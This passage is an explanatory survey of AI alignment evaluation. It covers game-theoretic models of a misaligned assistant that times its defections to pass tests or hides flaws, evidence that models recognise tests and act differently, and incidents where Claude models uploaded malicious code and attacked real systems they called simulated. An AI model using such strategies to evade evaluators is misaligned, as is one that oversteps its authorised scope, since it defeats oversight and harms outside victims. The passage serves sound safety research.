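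In both studies, the researchers had trained the models themselves, so they knew the assumed planner was roughly right. The formula depends on that knowledge, because it assigns a reward function to any model whose answers the original could also have given, even one trained only to imitate text. In that case the reward function just redescribes the change in behaviour, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. A narrowing distribution over rewards doesn't rule this out, since it usually narrows as data accumulates even if the true reward isn't among the candidates.

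Both groups also treated the training reward as the right answer. If a model had learned a different goal that led to the same answers on these prompts, as the CoinRun agents did on their training levels, the methods would infer the same reward and score just as well. Beigi and colleagues say they don't need the exact reward, only one that explains how training changed the model. They use this inferred reward to find reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward model, for example by padding its answers. But they need perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking first, so the method is less suited to finding problems that nobody has anticipated.

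### Do a model's choices fit one reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent has a reward function. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking of the three, so no way of scoring them can represent its choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score and allows for some randomness in the choices. The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

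Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent with scale.

The fitted scores may not describe what the models pursue. GPT-4o's scores implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. Both the choices and the denial are part of its policy, and the evaluator has to decide which reflects its values. The experiments also record which described outcomes models say they prefer, and a model might choose differently when it can act.

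In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They test whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers protecting a wetland to building a library, it should still prefer protecting the wetland when that includes restoring its wildlife. They took 100 of the earlier study's outcomes and had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They then compared each original and its six new versions with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each.

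When the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But against an unrelated outcome, a better version often had a lower win rate than a worse one. On average across 16 model configurations, the win rate rose or held steady with each better version in only 59.5% of cases. This ranged from 10% for a model that had only been pretrained on text to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

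Under this measure, a whole series failed if there was even a small drop, such as from ten choices out of 20 for one version to nine for the next. A model that always chose the unrelated outcome would also pass, because every version's win rate would be zero. The average curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect choices that didn't respond to the improvements.

Ajavi and colleagues also fitted a simple model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the language model chose the outcome being varied and one in which it didn't, the fitted model ranked them correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the seven versions. So the choices have a stable pattern, even though they often break the strict order.

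Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they found no clear improvement with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. However, the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. Reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

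Consistency also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, the models kept the right order in 89% of cases about life and species, but in only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. An evaluator who fits a utility function to a model's answers can therefore expect the function to be much more reliable on some subjects than on others.

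## What does testing show if the system may be trying to pass?

Under the rule of three, an assistant's failure rate is a fixed number that the evaluator has to estimate. But a system that pursues goals could adjust its failure rate to the test. Kovařík and colleagues study this possibility with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do. In their example, the coding assistant must pass all 1,000 tests before it is used 10,000 times. There is again a 50% chance that it is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to defect (write vulnerable code) once it is in use.

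To try to pass a test, the assistant only has to behave as if it were choosing the policy that best serves its goal. This doesn't require feelings or understanding, and even evolution can produce such behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers bred digital organisms and tried to avoid ones that copied themselves quickly by measuring copying rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly in every episode except the tests.

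If a misaligned assistant defects on a fixed 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests nearly rule out such an assistant. But if it recognises every test, it can comply 1,000 times and then defect 10,000 times. An aligned assistant also passes, so an initial 50% probability of misalignment stays at 50% however many tests the company runs. Volkswagen cheated this way with software that detected when a diesel car was in an emissions test and temporarily switched it to a low-emission mode. The tests still show that the assistant can write secure code, which helps if the worry is incompetence.

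### When tests and use look the same

Now suppose the tests are so realistic that the assistant can't tell them from real use. It must also have no memory of earlier tasks, or it could count them. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes it as a setting in which an agent can forget information it once had. An evaluator can create this condition for many AI systems by running a fresh copy for each task.

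The assistant then has to use the same probability of defecting, p, on every task. Say that each defection in use is worth 1 to it and each compliance in use is worth u. What it does in tests is worth nothing in itself, and neither is failing the tests. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)<sup>1,000</sup> × [p + (1 − p)u] × 10,000

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the rest is what the assistant gains afterwards. Take u = 0, so that complying in use is worth no more to the assistant than not being deployed. It gains nothing if it always complies, and it fails the first test if it always defects. A small increase in p, its probability of defecting, raises the gain from use by a fraction proportional to 1/p and lowers the chance of passing by a fraction proportional to 1,000/(1 − p). The best p for the assistant is where these are equal, at p = 1/1,001.

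At that rate, a misaligned assistant has a 37% chance of passing, so a clean record reduces the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. A misaligned assistant that passes will write ten vulnerable programs on average in 10,000 uses.

More tests would make the assistant defect less often, but they wouldn't catch it more often. With 100,000 tests, it would write a vulnerable program on about one task in 100,000, or about once in ten rounds of 10,000 uses, and it would still pass 37% of the time.

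For N tests and any u, the same calculation gives

p = 1 − (N/(N + 1)) × 1/(1 − u)

or p = 0 if the formula gives a negative number. The result is very sensitive to u:

| Worth of complying in use (defecting is worth 1) | Defection rate | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Vulnerable programs in 10,000 uses, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 5 |
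| 0 | 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 |
| −0.001 | 1 in 500 | 14% | 20 |
| −0.01 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |

Such tiny values matter because an assistant that passes will spend nearly all its time complying. If each compliance is worth 0.001, 10,000 of them are worth as much as ten defections, and the assistant won't risk losing them. It passes every test and does no harm, but the tests haven't revealed that it is misaligned, and it might behave differently in work unlike the tests. An assistant that slightly dislikes complying has less to lose by failing, so it defects more often and the tests usually catch it.

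### Detecting and deterring

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) introduced the idea of using imperfect recall in this way. It calls the two effects screening (detecting misaligned systems) and disciplining (making the undetected ones behave better).

In the main model, a misaligned system loses 1 by complying in deployment and gains R by defecting. It will never comply more than R/(R + 1) of the time, because deployment would then be worth less to it than failing the tests. If R = 9, it defects on at least 10% of tasks. If the evaluator rejects any system that defects once, the misaligned system is almost certain to fail a long test.

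A more lenient rule can be better when a bad result does limited damage. Suppose the evaluator deploys any system that complies in nearly 90% of a large number of tests. The system with R = 9 will comply just often enough to pass, and will then do good work nearly 90% of the time. Deploying it benefits the evaluator if the harm from a bad result is less than nine times the benefit from a good one. Security holes usually do far more harm than that, so the coding assistant needs the strict rule.

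The lenient rule also works only if the evaluator is bound by it. Once the evaluator expects good work 90% of the time, deploying the system is worthwhile whatever the tests show, and a system that foresees this has no reason to comply. The strict rule doesn't have this problem, because an evaluator who expects a net loss from a misaligned system would not want to deploy one that has just defected.

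Chen and colleagues also consider systems that remember earlier tasks, as an agent that keeps files might. The evaluator can still keep such a system uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 1,000, so that any task might be the real one. A system that dislikes complying does best to defect on its first task, which is real only one time in 1,001. But if the number chosen is zero, the evaluator has to deploy the system untested.

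Chen and colleagues prove that, without a binding commitment, testing a system with perfect memory never leaves the evaluator better off than deciding without tests. If the number of tests has an upper limit, a system that reaches the last possible task can infer that this task is real, and it defects. An evaluator who already thought the system too risky to deploy untested therefore won't deploy it at that point. The task before it then becomes the last one that could be real, and the same reasoning rules out deployment there and at every earlier task.

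These calculations assume that a forgetful system follows the plan that looked best before the tests began. Ariel Rubinstein and Michele Piccione showed in 1997 that a forgetful agent can have reason to change its plan partway through, even though it has learned nothing unexpected. Whether it changes its plan depends on how it estimates its place in the sequence and how it evaluates its options. Chen and colleagues assume the system sticks to its plan, but suggest that developers might be able to choose this part of a system's design.

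### Giveaway signs

It is hard to make tests perfectly realistic, so Chen and colleagues also analyse a system that occasionally sees an unmistakable sign of whether it is being tested or used. In use, the sign might be a mention of a real event that happened after the tests ended.

Suppose such a sign appears in one use in 100 and never in tests, and the assistant gains nothing by complying. It will always defect when it sees the sign, since that carries no risk. Defecting on other tasks risks failing the tests, but if there are 50 tests, their formula implies that the assistant should still defect on about 1% of the tasks without a sign. It then fails 39% of the time, and if it passes, it writes about 196 vulnerable programs in 10,000 uses.

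With 99 tests or more, the gamble is no longer worthwhile, because the assistant would lose all its later safe opportunities if it failed a test. It complies whenever the sign is absent, so it passes every test and then writes about 100 vulnerable programs. The company could run a million more tests and get the same result. Going from 50 tests to 99 nearly halves the harm, but it reduces the chance of catching the assistant from 39% to zero.

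This assumes the assistant is willing to wait. If it loses more each time it complies than about a hundredth of what it gains by defecting once, complying 99 times for one safe defection isn't worthwhile. It will then risk defecting on tasks without the sign, and enough tests will catch it.

Signs can also appear only in tests. If the assistant recognises 99% of the tests, it can comply in those, and it risks being caught only in the other ten. It then defects on about one in ten tasks without a sign. It still passes 37% of the time, but in use it now writes about 1,000 vulnerable programs.

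Most real clues are less certain than this. A prompt might look only a little more like a customer's than an evaluator's. In the example where complying is worth nothing, the assistant's best plan is to risk about one defection, on average, over the 1,000 tests. Without clues, that plan yields ten defections in 10,000 uses. If some clue is nine times as common in use as in tests, the assistant can defect only on tasks with that clue and do so 90 times. If the clue is 900 times as common, it can defect up to 9,000 times, provided the clue appears in at least that many uses.

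The same ratio, K, appeared in the 3K/n limit on the failure rate when real use differs from the tests. Only bad luck would make an accidental fault affect the inputs that testers neglected, but a strategic assistant seeks those inputs out.

Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests, an evaluator can catch a misaligned system that dislikes complying, even if the system receives clues. The proof requires that every clue the system might see also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. The number of tests needed grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

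### Harm that the evaluator can't recognise

So far, the company has noticed every defection. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", in which the assistant does whatever harm it can without any risk of detection, so the evaluator can't distinguish pretending from complying. The assistant might, for example, leave a security hole that the company's checks miss, or one that looks like an honest mistake.

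A misaligned assistant now never complies, because pretending is just as safe and gets it more. The earlier formula still applies if u is replaced with the value of pretending. So if a hidden flaw is worth at least a thousandth as much to the assistant as an obvious one, it will never defect openly when there are 1,000 tests. It will pass them all and then put hidden flaws in all 10,000 programs. Adding more tests would further discourage open defection but not hidden flaws.

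An aligned assistant that makes an honest mistake on one task in 1,000 fails the strict test 63% of the time, so the company might decide to tolerate up to ten failures in 1,000. A misaligned assistant can exploit this allowance. If it gains nothing from complying, its best plan is to defect on about 0.8% of tasks. It then passes about four times in five, and when it passes, it writes about 80 vulnerable programs in 10,000 uses.

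### A theorem about systems that know they are in a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, presents a more general result, which doesn't depend on what the system wants. It has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
2. The system's policy may depend on some signal of whether it is in a test.
3. Two hypotheses about the system's alignment imply the same behaviour on all the tested histories but different behaviour elsewhere.

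No test limited to those histories can distinguish the two hypotheses, because each possible set of test results has the same probability under both.

The third assumption contains almost all of the conclusion, because tests can't distinguish two systems that behave identically in every test. The proof doesn't need the signal in the second assumption, and would be just as valid for a system that couldn't detect when it was being tested. Moore's turnstile that lets everyone through after the 1,000th input already shows this.

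An evaluator needs to know whether the third assumption holds for a particular system, and the theorem doesn't help with that. If the evaluator has good reason to exclude every misaligned policy that would pass, the theorem no longer applies. The two hypotheses could also both be aligned, and then failing to tell them apart would do no harm. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the result is conditional, and doesn't claim that testing is useless or that a system which passes is deceptive.

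A simulation in the paper illustrates the theorem. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. The bridge always has blue guardrails in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. An evaluator who had removed the guardrails from a few tests would have noticed the difference at once.

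### How far behaviour can change between tests and use

A more informative result in the paper limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use. It treats the two as equally likely beforehand. The system's action can depend on which one it is in only through what the system observes, so the action can't carry more information about this than the observations do. If an action reveals little about whether the system is in a test, the system must act in much the same way in both. Santos-Grueiro's bound is

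difference ≤ √(2I)

where I is the information that the system's observations contain about whether it is in a test. The difference is the largest gap between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in use. The unit of information is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats.

Suppose the system can guess which one it is in correctly 60% of the time, and does equally well in tests and in use. Then

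I = ln 2 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.02

and the difference is at most √0.04, or about 0.2. There is also a more direct way to get this. If the system's best guess is right a fraction a of the time, the difference can't exceed 2a − 1, which is exactly 0.2 here. The direct limit is tighter for better guessers. At 99% accuracy it is 0.98, while √(2I) is 1.13, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

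A difference of 0.2 gives the assistant little information about whether it is being tested, but it still allows a lot of harm. An assistant that never defects in tests could defect in 2,000 of 10,000 uses. For the bound to guarantee no more than one expected vulnerable program in those 10,000 uses, the assistant would have to guess correctly whether it is being tested no more than 50.005% of the time.

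How much an assistant can exploit this depends on the kind of clue it has. Suppose every task gives it a weak clue that is right 60% of the time, both in tests and in use. A clue pointing to use is then 1.5 times as common in use as in tests. An assistant that gains nothing from complying would pass 37% of the time and write about 15 vulnerable programs. Suppose instead that it sees an unmistakable sign in 20% of uses and never in tests. Its guesses are again right 60% of the time, but it can pass every test and write 2,000 vulnerable programs. So to tell how much harm a system could do, an evaluator needs to know whether some signs appear only in use, as well as how often the system recognises tests.

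Weak clues can also add up over a long interaction. A system that sees 25 independent clues, each right 60% of the time, and goes with the majority will be right about 85% of the time. The limit on the difference then rises from 0.2 to about 0.7.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a companion paper, extends the bound to expected harm. If the harm from an action is at most B, expected harm in tests and in use can differ by at most B√(2I). The proof requires an action to do equal harm in both settings, but the paper's definition lets harm depend on the setting, in which case the bound can fail. For example, a vulnerable program might do no harm in a test and a great deal in use, even if the assistant has no information about which setting it is in.

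The companion paper also tries to make I smaller. A probe reads the language model's last layer and predicts which of two contexts the model is in. The researcher trains the model to make the probe fail while still doing its task. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to agree with false claims when the user seemed to be a flat-Earther. The probe's accuracy fell to chance at about half the maximum training pressure, but the model kept agreeing until the pressure was near its maximum.

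In another experiment, a model had learned to write insecure code when it saw a time-related trigger. The training suppressed this behaviour without making the probe fail in the same way. In some runs, a bad behaviour disappeared and then came back as the pressure increased. A failed probe doesn't establish that I is small, because the model may still hold the information in a form that this probe can't read. Santos-Grueiro describes the method as making such policies harder to implement rather than eliminating them.

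### Training a model to behave differently in tests

To show that a real language model can satisfy the theorem's assumptions, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model with 3 billion parameters, to switch policies. The training used about 1,500 examples, and each prompt included one of two standing instructions. The model had to output a label meaning "refuse" if the instruction indicated an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" if it indicated deployment. Both labels were harmless, so the model never had to produce a dangerous answer.

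The model chose the right label 100% of the time on new prompts with the original instructions. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning, and tested the model on 2,880 cases, half evaluation and half deployment. It chose the right label in only 459 cases (15.9%) and gave no valid label in two-thirds of them. When it did give a valid label, it nearly always chose "refuse", the right label for evaluation cases, so it was right in 458 of the 1,440 evaluation cases and only one of the 1,440 deployment cases.

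The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model that behaves perfectly under one set of test instructions and differently under another. But the poor results with reworded instructions suggest that the model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to the idea of being tested. An evaluator who varied the wording would quickly have noticed something odd.

Santos-Grueiro also argues that the result counts against relying on training to rule out this kind of switching by favouring simple policies. But the training data rewarded different outputs under the two instructions, so only a policy with a switch could have fitted the data. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would develop such a switch if its training didn't reward one.

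### What realistic tests can and can't do

The theorem allows a system to behave in any way outside the tests, but a system in the evaluation game doesn't have that freedom if it can't tell whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that realistic tests can both give a substantial chance of detecting misalignment and limit the harm done by misaligned systems that pass.

This limit on harm assumes that the assistant aims to defect as often as possible. Suppose instead that it needs to defect only once, such as by hiding a back door in an important system. Its best plan is then to defect on about one task in 4,200. It has a 79% chance of passing the 1,000 tests, and if it passes, a 91% chance of defecting at least once in 10,000 uses. To reduce the second chance to 1%, the company would need 990,000 tests, or 99 for every use.

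The assistant may also care what happens after it fails. Chen and colleagues point out that it might be less disciplined if it expected the company to replace it with a system with similar goals, because failing would then do less to set back those goals.

Chen and colleagues list three conditions a task must meet for their method to work. The evaluator must be able to simulate the task well enough, the evaluator must be able to judge how well the system did, and the system's choices must matter to its goals only when the task is real. A short, self-contained programming task might meet these conditions. A project that takes months and involves many people is much harder to simulate and judge, and they suspect that the most economically valuable work is often of this kind.

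Tests may not become more realistic as AI improves. More capable AI can help evaluators build convincing tests, but it can also be better at spotting them, and Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question which ability will improve faster. Models are also trained on much of the internet, so they may recognise any test discussed there.

A company can also restrict real use until it resembles the tests. It could, for example, remove dates and customers' names from requests and accept only the kinds of task it has tested. This makes signs that distinguish real use from a test rarer, but it also rules out the new and varied work the company most wanted a capable assistant for.

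## Can current models tell a test from real use, and do they act on it?

Realistic tests restrain a misaligned assistant only if it can't tell them from real work. Researchers have measured how well current models recognise tests, how often they mention that they might be in one, and how much this changes what they do. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still act as it otherwise would have.

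### Recognising a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known early benchmark in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gathered 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random test than to a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people found agents' transcripts easier to classify than ordinary chats.

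Even a score of 0.83 leaves a lot of room for a model to behave differently in tests and in real use. If half of its tasks were tests, a model with that score could guess which were tests with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on where its mistakes fall. By the 2a − 1 limit, its rate of bad behaviour could be up to 42 percentage points higher in use than in tests at the lower accuracy, and up to 66 points higher at the upper.

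Larger models tend to be better at telling a test from real use. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a power-law increase in this ability with size across 15 open-weight models, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Vincent Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models, which had shown almost no evaluation awareness, came close to American ones within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

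In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This is the highest figure so far.

The 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 covers only tests, so it doesn't show how often the model can tell tests from real use. If the model also suspected a test in 90% of real tasks, its suspicions would identify the setting correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If it suspected a test in 5% of real tasks, they would be correct about 96% of the time. An evaluator needs both rates to know how well a model can distinguish the two settings, but published figures often give only the rate in tests.

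### Saying so

The easiest measure is how often a model mentions testing in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Longterm Wiki reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 58% of one set of tests, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks), which reports that Apollo Research could not properly assess the model's alignment, in part because it saw so much evaluation awareness.

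Forkast reports that in Apollo's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment evaluations in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed as many and mentioned fewer of them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up testing on its own less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both could distinguish evaluation from deployment scenarios when asked.

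When a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, it is also becoming harder to tell whether the model suspected one. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI gave no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to. Still, a model that can do this much mathematics without writing it down can presumably also suspect a test without mentioning it.

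Anthropic therefore also looks at internal activity. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, states that in about 29% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic used a stricter definition for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

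By that definition, awareness of a test influenced Mythos 5.2 in more than two-fifths of its audits. But, as cheema objects, the system card gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The judge's score also relies on interpreting one transcript at a time. To measure an effect, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and see how its behavior changes.

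### Changing the belief

One way to test whether models act on evaluation awareness is to edit it in or out of their chain of thought. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes the results of such edits in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed evaluation awareness and less common when they inserted it. The tasks stayed the same, so the edits must have caused the change. However, the model was continuing from thoughts it hadn't written, and it may still have had suspicions that it hadn't written down.

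Anthropic has suppressed, in its models, the patterns of internal activity that represent being tested. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that this made Mythos Preview more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effect on deception or power-seeking. When Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.7, it saw a larger rise in deception than with earlier models.

These experiments show that the suppressed patterns affect behaviour, but the patterns may represent more than a belief about testing. A model that suspects a request is fake may also suspect that the requester has bad intentions. Suppressing both suspicions would make the model more helpful to someone planning harm, even if the belief about testing had no effect. A model that has stopped thinking about tests also doesn't necessarily believe that its situation is real.

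The simplest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, which peralice chose because the same change had been the most informative one in earlier work. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway.

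Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, got a different result on a larger scale. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compares six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests.

Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's correct objective raised their scores substantially, while giving them an incorrect one lowered their scores. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also stated an incorrect objective most often. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real use.

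This might also explain peralice's result. The added line mentioned a test, but it also told Fable 5.2 that its behaviour was what mattered. An experiment would have to vary the two separately to show which one reduced the cheating.

Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is weaker evidence about cause than their experiment, because the real tasks may have differed from the tests in other ways. But it shows that an evaluator can't assume test scores always make a model look safer than it is. Recognising a test can also lead a model to behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model was asked to find obscure information on the web, inferred that the question came from a benchmark, and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

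### Mistaking real use for a test

Models also mistake real systems for part of a test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfiguration had left the connection open.

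In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database. Throughout, Mythos 5 mostly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought. Anthropic initially took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

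Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of it to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody had asked the original this question directly. But the original addressed it in nearly three-quarters of its steps, and almost always concluded that what it saw was simulated.

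Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the code, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, but almost none did by the time it published the code.

To find out whether a different belief would have changed the outcome, Anthropic edited the transcript and let Mythos 5 continue from there.

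| Anthropic's change | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before the decision to upload | Wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acted outside its sandbox about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Added a flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the code by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
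| Added a reminder of which systems were in scope, immediately before a harmful step | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

In this incident, the model's stated belief had little effect on its actions until the evidence became unmistakable. A recent instruction had a large effect, but this faded within a few turns as the model carried on with its plan.

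In a security test where UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

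Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat a model's attack on a simulated victim as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model has already written that the victim is simulated. Their results support this, since a model that attacks in tests whether or not it expects to hurt someone may well do the same in real use.

The models responded differently to evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model, which Anthropic uses internally for research, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns from around that point it carried on.

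In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they noticed the tests. Results from a simulation that the models recognise can't show which explanation is right.

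### Making tests look real

Evaluators have tried to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic filtered its automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for realism, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Rewriting tests can also help, but sometimes only a little. Ivanov rewrote tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Models put the probability that the originals were tests at 0.90 to 0.98, and Longterm Wiki gives 0.80 to 0.90 for the rewritten versions. Ivanov later reported building scheming tests that models couldn't distinguish from real data.

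UK AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent's working environment inside an AI company. Souly and colleagues used it to test whether four models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. None of the models could reliably distinguish the test transcripts from real ones, so for these models and this kind of work, the result is better evidence than finding no sabotage in obvious tests. The models may still have noticed weaker clues that they were being tested.

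Another approach is to reuse real conversations. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers take conversations from a recent deployment, remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each one, and let the new model continue. The prompts are realistic because real users wrote them, but those users were talking to an earlier model, so the prompts can miss new uses that a more capable model will attract. If the new model takes an action, such as running a program or sending an email, the evaluator also has to simulate the result, which may reveal that it is a test.

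If a model suspected a test everywhere, tests would have less need to be realistic. Ivanov argues that suspicion during real use is an acceptable side effect, because what matters is that the model can't tell tests from real use. Test results would then be evidence of real behaviour. After the 2026 incidents, though, an evaluator would also want to know how the model treats people it believes are simulated. Anthropic's tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one but expects other gaps remain.

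Some realistic test conditions are also too dangerous to provide. An open internet connection makes a security test more convincing, but it let Mythos 5 reach real people. UK AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders, but a working connection could then become a sign that a task is real.

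## Can a behaviour be hidden so that no feasible test finds it?

An evaluator can imitate most signs of real use, but not a cryptographic trigger. Someone who builds or modifies a model can make it misbehave only on inputs that carry a special code, which nobody can feasibly produce without a secret key.

An evaluator who can only guess cannot feasibly find even a plain ten-token trigger. But someone who examines the weights might find it, and anyone who sees it used once can reuse it. A cryptographic trigger can avoid both weaknesses.

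### Triggers that only the attacker can make

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decisions. It could then charge customers for advice on which digits of their applications to change to get approved. The bank's accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications don't trigger it.

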